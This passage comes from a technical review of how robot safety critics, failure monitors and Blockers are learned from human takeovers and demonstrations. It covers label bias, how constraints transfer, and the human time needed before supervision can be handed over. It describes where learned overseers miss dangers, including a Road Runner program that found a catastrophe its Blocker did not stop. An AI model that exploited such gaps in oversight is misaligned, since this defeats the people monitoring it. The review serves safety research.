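The error is largest where the supervisor is most reliable. Suppose all ten rescues took place at one blind corner, where the supervisor never missed a danger. The supervisor's skilled rescues prevented every crash there, so the critic gives the robot's reckless, fast approach a risk of zero. A filter that relies on this critic would leave the corner unprotected. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the opposite error, pessimism, in which a cautious action looks bad because of the reckless ones that follow.

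In principle, the critic can correct for the rescue by using the robot's own next action in the Bellman equation instead of the supervisor's. But this requires an estimate of what happens when the robot takes that action at the corner. If the supervisor always took over there, the log doesn't contain this information, and the network has to extrapolate from data collected elsewhere.

The critic trained on takeovers recognises the corner but overestimates the risk by a factor of about eight. *Q-OIL* found that people also step in when a robot makes poor progress, so many of the 90 needless takeovers may be unrelated to danger. The critic also learns nothing about the danger behind the two crashes, because the supervisor overlooked it. Its forecasts can go out of date if the supervisor's threshold for stepping in drifts.

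Takeovers do provide more training examples than crashes. With only two crashes in 1,000 runs, the true crash rate under supervision could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.7%, and a network can't learn much from two examples about which situations are dangerous. It can learn far more from a hundred takeovers, even if most of them were unnecessary.

### Recovering the hidden accidents

One remedy is to replay each takeover in a simulator. The engineer loads the state just before the supervisor stepped in, lets the robot's policy continue, and records whether it crashes. A perfect simulator would find the ten hidden crashes and bring the total to the correct 12. But if the simulator wrongly predicted a crash for 5% of the 90 harmless takeovers, it would add four or five false crashes, nearly a third of all the crashes it found.

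If the task is harmless, researchers can instead run it twice, with and without a supervisor. *Body and Soul* (2026) does this with a robot policy called Xiaomi and an AI model, Astra, as its supervisor. Alone, the policy failed in 85 scenes. *Body and Soul* identifies the type of error in 79 of these, and the policy succeeded in 35 of the 79 with Astra's help. Supervision helped more often when the robot had done things in the wrong order (5 of 9 scenes succeeded with help) than when it had chosen the wrong object (6 of 20).

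The paired runs also included 11 cases where the robot succeeded without supervision but failed with it, and Astra had intervened in all of them. In three cases, its corrective grasp missed and the takeover tool then kept the gripper closed, which prevented another attempt. In another, Astra told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn. A log of only the supervised runs would show 35 ordinary successes and 11 ordinary failures, with no sign that the supervisor had changed the outcomes.

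Another remedy is to label takeovers and failures separately and train a critic on each. The takeover critic can predict how much work the supervisor will have without treating all of it as danger. An engineer who wants a single estimate can weight the takeovers. If a review of a random sample shows that one in ten was necessary, each takeover counts as 0.1 of a crash, so 100 takeovers and 2 crashes count as $100\times0.1+2=12$ crashes, which gives the correct average. But this gives a rescue at the blind corner the same weight as a needless takeover in an empty lobby, so the critic's estimates still don't show which place is dangerous.

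Better weights would depend on the reason for each takeover. *DRARL* (2025) looks for these reasons automatically and uses them to retrain a driving policy. It defines the reason for a disengagement as a period of behaviour that the policy had rarely encountered. This can help engineers find gaps in the training data, but like HG-DAgger's doubt metric, it measures unfamiliarity rather than danger.

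All of these remedies need a log that records the action the robot proposed, the action that took effect, and who was in control at each step. If the supervisor's braking is logged as the robot's, the critic learns that the robot brakes at blind corners. The outcome of a rescued run should count as unknown rather than safe. Deleting the 100 runs with takeovers doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves 2 crashes in 900 runs, or 0.22%, and removes most of the dangerous situations.

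### Failure detectors for current robot policies

Several detectors from 2025 and 2026 monitor large robot policies, including vision-language-action models, and many learn from whether the robot completed its task. *EqC* (2026) labels every failed run as needing intervention and every successful run as not needing it. It argues against using novelty as the signal, because a good policy can handle unfamiliar scenes, while a robot in a familiar scene can still fail when an object slips. Labeling runs by outcome is sound if the robot works alone, but in a supervised run, a human rescue could turn a failure into a success, and the robot's mistake would then be labeled as not needing intervention.

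*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector trained on images from successful and failed runs with a network that predicts how a proposed action will change the detector's input. Like a safety critic, the system can therefore estimate the risk of an action before the robot carries it out.

Other detectors look for signs of trouble in the robot's behaviour. Sentinel, a monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), uses one component to detect erratic changes in the robot's choice of actions and a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress. It detects failures as they happen and isn't designed to predict them. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) also combines two signals. One works well when the robot makes fast, jerky movements, and the other when it keeps repeating a failed action. Only the combination was reliable across tasks. A robot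 that keeps repeating an action may need help without being dangerous, so these detectors, like a takeover log, group some harmless failures with dangerous ones.

Some systems use a detector to decide when a person or a backup policy should take over. *ARMADA* (2025) calls a human when it detects a failure. Over three rounds of testing, its human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, the earlier system from *Robot Learning on the Job*. ARMADA needed more interventions than Sirius in the first round, so it had more room to improve. Lin and colleagues keep updating the value estimates used to start and end an automatic takeover, so that the robot regains control sooner as its own policy improves. But fewer interventions aren't necessarily safer. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that withholding necessary help can undermine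 safety.

### The closest comparison of the two labels

*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to comparing labels from takeovers with labels from failures. The researchers train a classifier to treat the moments before a human takeover as failures. A learned model simulates 200 possible futures, each ten steps long, and the robot asks for help if the predicted states look like failures persistently enough. The robot also asks for help in unfamiliar states. The researchers compare this system with Thrifty-DAgger, which estimates risk with a value function trained on actual failures and also measures disagreement between policies.

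A person supervised a robot arm in each of four tasks, and the researchers compared the steps that each system flagged with those the person considered failures. The overlap is the number of steps that both the system and the person flagged, divided by the number that either flagged. The table also gives the success rate in the third round of use, when the robot could call for human help.

| Task | Overlap: takeover labels | Overlap: Thrifty-DAgger | Success: takeover labels | Success: Thrifty-DAgger |
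|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 0.279 | 0.153 | 100% | 88.1% |
| Threading (simulated) | 0.317 | 0.044 | 98.7% | 77.5% |
| Coffee pod packing | 0.205 | 0.089 | 92.5% | 57.5% |
| Gear assembly | 0.255 | 0.197 | 82.9% | 70.0% |

The overlap scores favour the system trained on takeovers because they measure agreement with human takeovers. A critic that correctly ignored needless takeovers would score worse. The success rates are a fairer test, and the researchers kept the number of interventions similar. But the systems differ in much more than their labels, and Liu and colleagues attribute the higher success rates to the model that looks ahead. Thrifty-DAgger's value function rose as the robot made progress, so a fixed threshold caused false alarms early in a task and misses towards the end. Only one person supervised each task, and most mistakes were easy to correct.

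Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of failure labels and takeover labels. Researchers could train the same critic on the same runs, once with each kind of label, and test both versions against what would have happened without the supervisor. They could do this in a simulator with human supervisors by saving the state before each takeover and letting the robot continue from there alone.

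## Whether learned constraints carry over to new tasks, machines and supervisors

A constraint trained on one robot's log may later be used to check a retrained policy, a new delivery route or a heavier robot, or to replace a different supervisor. Each change can make the constraint fail in a different way. Nearly all the theory and experiments on such transfer concern constraints inferred from safe demonstrations, and very few studies have applied a constraint learned from interventions in a new setting.

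### A new policy on the same machine

Suppose a constraint lets a dangerous action through on a share $\varepsilon$ of the steps in its test data. If a new policy makes no state-action pair more than $\kappa$ times as common as in that data, the new share is at most $\kappa\varepsilon$. A constraint that fails on 0.1% of test steps could therefore fail on up to 5% of steps if the new policy makes some pairs up to fifty times as common. If the new policy reaches pairs that never appear in the test data, this bound doesn't apply.

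A policy trained to maximise reward under a fixed constraint tends to make $\kappa$ large where the constraint fails, as the Road Runner program did when it found a case its Blocker missed. But the Pong Blocker stopped programs it had never supervised from causing any catastrophes.

### Many tasks instead of one

In the hall with the staircase, an algorithm trained only on the expert's trips to the charger tends to learn that the storeroom is off-limits too, because the expert never had a reason to enter it. This mistake doesn't affect trips to the charger, but it becomes a problem when a new task requires entering the storeroom, such as fetching a mop.

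Kim and colleagues address this by pooling demonstrations of $K$ tasks with different rewards but the same safety rule. The policy player now trains one policy per task. The constraint player considers only constraints that every expert satisfies, and picks the one that maximises

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_i^k)-J_c(\pi_E^k)\big)$$

where $\pi_i^k$ is the learner's policy for task $k$ in round $i$ and $\pi_E^k$ is the expert's. One recording of somebody fetching a mop is enough to rule out any constraint that forbids the storeroom. The staircase stays forbidden, because learners keep trying to cross it and no expert does.

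The main experiment used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but every step inside one had a cost. In ten tasks, it had to travel from the left side to different cells on the right. With demonstrations of all ten tasks, the learned policies matched the experts' reward and violations after a single round, and after further rounds the learned constraint included most of the walls. A constraint learned from only one task included walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks.

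Training ten separate constraints and then taking their average or maximum didn't work either. This is to be expected if each constraint forbids whatever its own expert didn't visit, because nine of the ten constraints would then forbid a cell that only one expert crossed.

The policies were tested on the same ten tasks that supplied the demonstrations, so the recovered walls are only indirect evidence about an eleventh. For new tasks, Kim and colleagues offer a statistical guarantee. If tasks come at random from a fixed distribution, the number needed grows as

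$$K\sim\frac{T^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal F_c|}{\delta}$$

where $T$ is the length of a run, $|\mathcal F_c|$ is the number of candidate constraints, $\epsilon$ is the permitted error and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, but squaring the number of candidates at most doubles the requirement. The guarantee covers average cost and reward over the distribution. If one delivery in a thousand passes the staircase, a constraint that ignores the staircase can still have a good average.

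Another remedy is to penalise prohibitions. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) adds a term to the training objective that favours the smallest constraint able to explain the demonstrations. The learned constraint is then more likely to leave the storeroom open, but it also leaves open any dangerous place that nobody had reason to enter during the recorded task.

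Some constraints have also worked in rearranged surroundings. In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023), a robot learned a constraint for carrying a tray and then carried it safely around a T-shaped object it hadn't encountered before.

### Mixtures of safe demonstrations

Lindner and colleagues take a more cautious approach, which doesn't require knowing what reward each demonstrator was pursuing. They describe a policy by the average total of each of several features, such as seconds spent speeding. They assume every hidden cost is a weighted sum of these features, so the limits on cost are linear. If several policies meet a linear limit, every mixture of them meets it too.

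Suppose three safe drivers have the following averages per trip.

| Driver | Seconds of speeding | Seconds of following too closely |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

A new policy that averages 1.5 seconds of speeding and 0.5 of following too closely must be safe, because its averages equal those of someone who drives like A on half of all trips, like B on a quarter and like C on a quarter. A policy that averages 2 and 1 doesn't match any mixture of the three drivers. It may be safe, but the hidden rule could be $2x+3y\le6$, where $x$ is speeding and $y$ is following too closely. All three drivers obey this rule, but the second policy breaks it with a total of 7. Lindner and colleagues prove the general result that demonstrations alone can guarantee the safety of all such mixtures, but of no other policies.

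A mixture here means choosing between whole policies, not blending their actions. If one driver passes a tree on the left and another passes it on the right, averaging their steering would send the car into the tree. The method would reject the averaged policy as long as collisions are one of the features, since neither driver ever collides, but it doesn't protect against dangers that the features leave out.

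Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted to mixtures just replays old behaviour and may do very badly on a new task. In the grid worlds that Lindner and colleagues tested, their method performed exactly as well as replaying the most suitable demonstration. But in a driving simulator, it learned from left and right turns at a junction and then had to go straight on. With about 200 demonstrations, it stayed safe and earned a high reward, while replaying did much worse. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on the features, because features that only summarise a trip leave room for behaviour nobody demonstrated.

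The method sometimes found no policy within the safe set and fell back on a controller that stopped before the junction and earned no reward, so part of its safety record came from stopping. Every policy it found in the set was safe. Methods that learned a shared penalty broke the rules more often when the reward changed, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

### What demonstrations can and cannot settle

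Recovering a constraint exactly takes a very large and varied set of experts, 400 for the small hall described earlier. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, aim only to find which parts of the constraint the data determine. They assume a form for the constraint, such as a box with unknown edges, and consider every version under which each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning that no small permitted change would improve the demonstration.

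A state is guaranteed safe if all these versions of the constraint permit it and guaranteed unsafe if all forbid it. Otherwise the answer is "unsure". To check a state, a solver searches for a version that forbids it, and if none exists, the state is safe. If the assumed form of the constraint is correct and the demonstrations are locally optimal, the true constraint is one of these versions, so any classification they all share must be correct.

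Examples by Chou and colleagues show that some demonstrations reveal little about the constraints behind them. In one, two paths bent around a box, but a line with no thickness would have explained both bends, so the method couldn't certify any area as safe or unsafe. In another, the method could again identify nothing when the demonstrator might have preferred long paths, because that preference could explain a detour without an obstacle. It recovered the whole obstacle when the demonstrator's preferences had ten times as many unknown parameters but always favoured short paths.

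They also used five human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, to teach a robot arm to serve drinks without spilling them, hitting the furniture or crowding the customer. The solver found 15 unknown limits in 17 seconds, and the arm used them to plan new movements. Checking whether a single state was guaranteed safe or unsafe took about as long, so a robot would need to work out its safe regions in advance.

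Theory on transfer beyond these cases is still at an early stage. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies when an inferred constraint still leads to near-optimal behaviour in a new environment, and finds a trade-off between simpler inference and better generalisation. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that inferred rewards carry over efficiently to new tasks only if the learner takes safety into account.

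### A constraint learned on another machine

Changing the machine causes a different problem, because demonstrations can't separate the accident from the states where that machine can no longer prevent it. Qadri and colleagues point out that researchers often test inverse constraint learning on very agile simulated robots. If a robot can stop almost instantly, the set of states where it can no longer avoid a collision is hardly larger than the obstacle. The learned constraint then looks like a map of the obstacles, so it seems to suit any machine.

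Suppose an engineer takes the 45-metre line from the braking car's takeover log and applies it to a truck that brakes at only 4 m/s². The result depends on how the engineer uses the line. A filter might wait until the truck reaches the line and then brake, or a new policy might treat everything beyond the line as forbidden and plan to stop before it.

| Vehicle and speed | Distance needed to stop | Filter brakes at the line | Policy must stop before the line |
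|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 20 m/s | 25 m | Stops 20 m from the wall | Brakes from 70 m |
| Truck at 20 m/s | 50 m | Hits the wall at 6 m/s | Brakes from 95 m |
| Car at 10 m/s | 6.25 m | Stops 39 m from the wall | Brakes from 51 m |
| Truck at 10 m/s | 12.5 m | Stops 32.5 m from the wall | Brakes from 57.5 m |

The filter acts too late for the fast truck and earlier than necessary for the slow car. The retrained policy always acts in time, but it leaves 45 metres of road unused in every case. If the truck has to load at a bay beside the wall, no policy can reach it without violating the constraint.

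Qadri and colleagues analyse the second use, where a new policy is trained to stay out of the exact set of states from which another machine cannot avoid failure. At 20 m/s, the truck's set covers the last 50 metres. A car trained with that set must also stay 50 metres away at that speed, although it needs only 25. Moving a constraint to a more agile machine therefore makes that machine too cautious.

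Moving the set to a less agile machine does no harm if the set is exact and the policy is retrained. The car's set forbids the last 25 metres at 20 m/s, and a truck policy that plans to stay out of it will brake from 50 metres, which the truck needs to do anyway. In general, a machine outside its own unavoidable-failure set can stay outside it forever, so it can also stay outside any smaller set within it, including the more agile machine's. Qadri and colleagues' claim that a less agile machine also becomes too cautious, unless the original machine was so agile that its set was just the obstacle, therefore doesn't follow from their definitions. Without retraining, a last-moment filter with the car's set would brake the truck at 25 metres, and the truck would hit the wall at 14 m/s.

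Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the failure set itself by learning a constraint for each of several machines and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. For the car and the truck, this gives the car's set, so the result is only as tight as the constraint for the most agile machine. Slow driving should also help, because at 1 m/s the car needs 6 centimetres to stop, which puts the boundary at that speed almost at the wall.

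They also suggest learning from features that don't depend on the machine. One such feature might be the distance left after an emergency stop, calculated from each vehicle's own braking ability. Keeping that distance above zero is a correct rule for both the car and the truck.

These arguments are theoretical, but some experiments have tested transfer by changing the machine or its surroundings. Anwar and colleagues inferred a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot, then applied it to a point-like robot and a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Both reached expert-level performance. The point-like robot has no legs, so the constraint had to depend on something all three robots have, such as position.

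Lindner and colleagues learned constraints in simulated traffic with very defensive drivers and tested them in traffic with very aggressive ones. Their method stayed safe, but replaying the demonstrations did not. This fits the theory, because their limits apply to outcomes such as the average number of crashes. A policy retrained in the new traffic must keep those averages within the limits, whereas a limit on distance would still reflect the old traffic.

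### States that nobody demonstrated

All these changes can put a machine in states that its data doesn't cover. A constraint raises false alarms if it treats every unfamiliar state as dangerous, and misses real dangers if it treats them all as safe. Two methods from 2026 use safe demonstrations to estimate whether such states are safe.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, ask which alternatives the expert should have preferred. They train a model of the machine's motion on the demonstrations, make small random changes to the expert's actions and simulate the next $H$ steps. Each simulated path gets the score

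$$\hat J=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r(s_h,a_h)+\gamma^H\hat V(s_H)$$

where $\hat V$ estimates the reward still to come. If the changed path scores higher than the expert's own actions, the method takes this as evidence of a rule against it and trains the constraint to give the path a high value. In the hall, a nudge towards the staircase shortens the trip and so counts as forbidden. A nudge towards the storeroom lengthens it and gets no label.

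If the expert is optimal and both the model and $\hat V$ are exact, any path that scores higher than the expert's must break the constraint somewhere. Zhang and colleagues don't expect these conditions to hold exactly. If an expert took a longer route out of habit, the method would wrongly prohibit the shorter one. In one test, they used a single demonstration to locate a boundary that a simulated robot must not cross. They estimated its position as −2.05, but the true position was −3, so the estimate ruled out 0.95 units of safe ground. They link this error to demonstrations that met the optimality conditions less closely.

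In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for the main earlier method, which was also given recordings that could include violations. Every method had to mark exactly 15% of positions as unsafe, so this score measures whether the prohibitions were in the right place, not whether a method tends to forbid too much. In five tasks with simulated walking and running robots, policies trained with the new constraints spent 35% to 97% fewer steps in violation than policies trained with the earlier method's constraints. The simulated paths are least reliable far from the demonstrations, where the learned model of motion has no data.

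In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) change the value function rather than infer a constraint. Their method, SafeQIL, uses a classifier to estimate the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations. In unfamiliar states, the learner receives a penalty of $\ln\phi(s)$ instead of the task reward. The penalty is −0.7 at a probability of 0.5 and −4.6 at 0.01. SafeQIL also discourages the learner from valuing an unfamiliar state above a similar demonstrated one. This stops the learner from overestimating the rewards in unfamiliar states, while still letting it learn how to get back to familiar ones.

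People recorded 40 demonstration runs of each task with a keyboard, and none incurred any cost. The table compares average results per run.

| Simulated task | Cost: ordinary learner | Cost: SafeQIL | Reward: SafeQIL | Reward: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 49 | 34 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle within boundaries | 392 | 29 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 299 | 70 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 245 | 57 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

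SafeQIL reduced costs by 30% to 92%, but none of its policies came close to the human's cost of zero. Its reward was negative in the last two tasks, so some of its safety came from not doing the task. Two methods that infer an explicit constraint did worse in the first task. Their main configurations had costs of about 63, higher than the cost of the learner with no constraint. SafeQIL also learns by acting in the environment, so it can break the rules during training.

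Other methods adjust the constraint according to how uncertain it is given the data. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe one in which the user sets a confidence level, and the method aims for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. Another method separates randomness in the environment from uncertainty due to a lack of data, and was robust when demonstrations were few or noisy. A higher confidence level lets through less unsafe behaviour but forbids more safe behaviour, so these methods make the trade-off explicit but do not remove it.

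### A different supervisor

Most of the theory above assumes a single true constraint that all demonstrators share. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that real constraints can change over time, depend on context and come from an expert's own experience. When a car merges onto a motorway, for example, the right constraint depends on traffic, road conditions and weather.

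If demonstrators have different standards, the guarantee for mixtures weakens. Suppose one driver accepts an average of 3 seconds of speeding per trip and another accepts only 1. A mixture can average 2 seconds, which the first would accept and the second would not. Papadopoulos and Vouros mention a method that treats demonstrations as coming from several kinds of expert and infers a separate constraint for each kind. The method improved the recovered constraints and the resulting behaviour.

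Pooling takeovers from different supervisors can make a classifier rate a position near the wall as safer than one farther away. Suppose Ana always takes over at 45 metres from the wall and Ben at 30, and each supervises half of the runs. Half of all runs then have a takeover at 45 metres. Between 45 and 30 metres, the car is still in control only in Ben's runs, where there are no takeovers until 30 metres. A classifier trained on the car's own steps would therefore learn that 45 metres is fairly dangerous, 40 metres is perfectly safe and 30 metres is certain to need a takeover. If the log records who was supervising, the engineer can prevent this by fitting each person's takeover distance separately.

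A change of machine can also change the supervisor's behaviour. A supervisor who knows that the truck has weak brakes will take over earlier than with the car, while one who doesn't may take over too late. The model by McPherson and colleagues could help adapt an old log, because it separates the supervisor's margin from the machine they imagine. Adding the 5.2-metre margin fitted in the earlier example to the truck's real stopping distance at 20 m/s gives a boundary of about 55 metres. But this assumes that the supervisor would want the same margin for a heavier vehicle.

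### How little the intervention studies cover

Intervention logs record which actions a person rejected, so constraints learned from them might transfer better than those learned from safe demonstrations. But few researchers have tested this.

The Pong Blocker supervised new policies, but they all played the same game under the same rule. Kahn and colleagues' robot drove on new pavements, but its body and task stayed the same. McPherson and colleagues tested each fitted boundary only with the participant it came from.

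Researchers do not seem to have published any test of whether a constraint learned from human takeovers carries over to a different task, a machine with different dynamics or a different supervisor. A driving simulator would be enough for a first test. Two groups of people could each supervise a car and a truck on two routes. Researchers could then train a constraint on each combination of group, vehicle and route, and count its misses and false alarms on all the others.

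## Handing supervision from the human to the learned model

A supervisor can leave once a learned constraint prevents enough accidents on its own. The expected number of accidents after that is the number of dangerous actions the machine will attempt, multiplied by the share that the constraint misses. Neither number has to be zero, but someone has to estimate both, which is difficult when dangerous actions are rare. The decision also depends on how attentive the supervisor is, because an inattentive one also misses many dangerous actions.

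Saunders and colleagues needed only a few hours of human supervision to train each Atari Blocker, but they calculated that harder tasks would take far longer.

### How long the human has to watch

Their formula for the human's time $C$ has three factors:

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the average time a person needs to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophic observation, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the log contained 120 catastrophic examples. The total is $0.8\times166\times120=15{,}936$ seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

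The Pong log took little human time to collect because the untrained program kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to stay out, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from a program that already avoided the zone this well would have taken $0.8\times100{,}000\times120=9.6$ million seconds. That is about 110 days of watching around the clock, or 333 eight-hour shifts.

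Training an overseer therefore takes more human time when the program being supervised is safer. Nearly all of that time goes into confirming that safe actions are safe, and a careful program rarely takes any other kind. Better learning algorithms can either reduce or increase the time needed. A program that learns from less data explores the whole game sooner, so the human sees every kind of danger earlier, but it also stops attempting catastrophes sooner.

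Supervision takes even longer when dangers appear late in a task. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a player can die by walking off a ledge, and programs from 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimated that supervising those frames would take a person at least a year. At the 0.8 seconds per frame measured for Pong, it would take two and a half years without a break.

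Faster labelling can't solve the problem, since people need at least 0.1 seconds per observation, only eight times faster than in Pong. There is more room to reduce $\rho$. Saunders and colleagues suggest programs that explore aggressively at first, or that have practised finding catastrophes in a simulation. Their dangerous attempts do no harm as long as the supervisor blocks all of them. The failures that Li and colleagues staged with a robot arm also provide many dangerous examples in a short time. People could also explain why an action is catastrophic, which makes each label slower but might reduce the number of examples the Blocker needs.

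### What a perfect test score proves

Even if training needs few examples, testing needs many. A Blocker with a miss rate of $m$ catches all of $n$ dangerous test examples with probability $(1-m)^n$. The highest miss rate that a perfect score leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a score 5% of the time:

$$(1-m)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad m=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

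For 120 examples, this gives a limit of 2.5%. If the machine then attempts 1,000 catastrophes, a Blocker with that miss rate lets about 25 through. A single miss in the test would raise the limit to 3.9%.

The real Pong test was weaker because the whole log contained only 120 examples, and most of them presumably went into training. If the researchers had held out a fifth, a perfect score on those 24 examples would still have been compatible with a miss rate of 12%.

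Combined with the labour formula, this calculation gives the human time needed to establish a low miss rate. The table assumes 0.8 seconds per observation and no misses in the test.

| Miss rate to rule out | Dangerous test examples | Human time, reckless machine ($\rho=166$) | Human time, careful machine ($\rho=100{,}000$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 120 | 4.4 hours | 111 days |
| 1% | 300 | 11 hours | 278 days |
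| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4.6 days | 7.6 years |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 46 days | 76 years |

The fewer catastrophes a machine attempts, the less reliable its Blocker needs to be, but the attempts may never stop. The trained Pong program still attempted 0.012 catastrophes per episode, so a Blocker that missed 2.5% of them would let one through roughly every 3,300 episodes.

False alarms are much easier to measure, since the same log contains nearly 20,000 safe observations. Both estimates assume that future actions will resemble those in the test, which wasn't true in Road Runner.

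### What stops at the handover

Once the human stops supervising, the log gets no new examples. After 16 million frames, roughly 800 times as many as the Blocker's log contained, the Road Runner program found a new kind of death that the Blocker didn't prevent. A human supervisor could have blocked it and added it to the log. Without one, the program could repeat it until the researchers looked at the videos.

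False alarms also become harder to detect than misses. A miss can end in an accident that somebody may notice, but when the Blocker stops a harmless action, the machine never carries it out and nobody finds out that it was safe. The penalty then teaches the machine to stop proposing that action. If engineers retrain the Blocker on its own decisions, every false alarm becomes another training example of a dangerous action.

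A person can correct some of this by reviewing a random sample of blocked actions, without carrying them out. Suppose a machine proposes a million actions, of which 1,000 are dangerous. The Blocker catches 980 of these and also blocks 0.5% of the safe actions, or 4,995. About 84 of every 100 blocks are then false alarms, so a short review would expose the problem. Finding the 20 misses is much harder, because they are among 994,025 permitted actions and a random sample of 100 has a 0.2% chance of containing one.

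The machine also keeps changing as it trains, so a miss rate measured at the handover becomes less informative over time.

### Bringing the person back

Saunders and colleagues propose several phases of human supervision, with the person returning as the machine's behaviour shifts. Visits on a fixed schedule would produce few useful labels. A person can judge 4,500 observations in an hour, so if the machine attempts one catastrophe per 100,000 observations, a dangerous example would appear about once every 22 hour-long visits.

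It makes more sense for the person to return when the machine is about to do something new. In Montezuma's Revenge, the person could take a break while the program explores rooms that the Blocker already handles, and come back when the program is about to enter a new one. The person doesn't always have to be ready to take control, because the system can hold an unfamiliar action until someone has judged it. This works for tasks that can be paused, such as a game or a software agent's work, but not for a car approaching a wall.

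This arrangement still depends on recognising rare events. Saunders and colleagues point out that the rule for calling the human must catch every new kind of catastrophe that the Blocker wouldn't stop. It is hard to show that a novelty detector is this reliable because of the same shortage of dangerous examples.

The method from Chirra and colleagues shows an evaluator a run only if it contains enough unfamiliar states. It multiplies each state's features by a random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results, which form a code. Similar states tend to get the same code, and a state counts as unfamiliar if no labelled state shares its code. Nobody has to choose a schedule for the requests, which came to about 1,950 in one test. But the evaluator sees each run only after it has happened, so the method saves labelling time without preventing accidents during training.

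### Asking for help within a budget

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let a robot request help during a task instead of having a person watch it. The robot asks when a state is either novel or risky. Novelty is the disagreement between several policies trained on the human's actions. Risk is

$$\text{Risk}(s,a)=1-Q_{\mathcal G}(s,a)$$

where $Q_{\mathcal G}(s,a)$ estimates the discounted probability that the robot will complete its task. The second measure is useful when the robot is stuck in a familiar place, for example with a ring wedged against the side of the peg it should go over.

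The supervisor chooses a budget for help requests, such as 1% of steps. The method then sets each threshold at the level that only 1% of the robot's past states exceeded. To get control back, the robot has to propose an action close to the human's, and the risk of its current state has to be below the median of its past states. This stricter condition stops control from passing back and forth.

The budget limits how much of the person's time the robot can take, so it doesn't correspond to any particular level of safety. If 5% of situations are dangerous, a threshold that selects 1% will miss most of them, but the robot will still ask for help even if no situations are dangerous. Risk here also means failing the task, including harmless failures.

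Ten people tested the method by supervising three simulated robots that threaded rings over pegs. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three robots and decide when to step in. With the other methods, the robots signaled for help, and people played a card-matching game between requests. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger request help when they predict a large difference between the robot's action and the human's, and LazyDAgger keeps the human in control for longer.

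| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Rings placed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Compared with having people watch the robots constantly, ThriftyDAgger reduced interventions by 25% and human actions by 9%, while the robots placed 80% more rings. It reduced the attention required from people even more, since they could do something else between requests.

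With a single robot, the comparison is less clear. During training, ThriftyDAgger needed fewer interventions than HG-DAgger per successful episode (0.88 compared with 1.49), but more than twice as many human actions (43.6 compared with 20.3). Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as

$$B=C\,(L+I)$$

where $C$ is now the number of interventions, $L$ is the time lost in switching control, measured in steps, and $I$ is the number of human actions per intervention. On these figures, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden only if each switch costs more than about 38 steps. However, the formula leaves out the time that an HG-DAgger supervisor spends watching a robot that needs no help.

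After training, the robot succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts with ThriftyDAgger and 57 of 100 with HG-DAgger. With human help, it succeeded in all 20 attempts with either method. ThriftyDAgger's result fell to 18 of 20 without its risk measure and 12 of 20 without its novelty measure, so it benefited from both. However, 20 successes in 20 attempts are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 14%.

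### Monitors that learn from earlier interventions

The runtime monitor by Liu and colleagues treats the moments before past takeovers as failures, so in the first round of use a person has to watch everything and intervene when necessary. In later rounds, the person looks only when the monitor alerts them. To reduce false alarms, the monitor flags a likely failure only if five of the last ten states look bad.

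The robot and its human helper got better together between the second round and the third. Their success rate rose by 9 percentage points at packing coffee pods and by about 3 at assembling gears. To account for human effort, Liu and colleagues use the score

$$\frac{\text{success rate}}{1+H/T}$$

where $H$ is the number of human interventions and $T$ is the number of time steps. Their monitor scored about 16% better than the earlier methods on average. The score is a poor guide to whether a person can leave a dangerous task, though. A robot that always succeeds, but with $H/T=0.5$, scores 0.67. So does a robot that never gets help and fails a third of the time.

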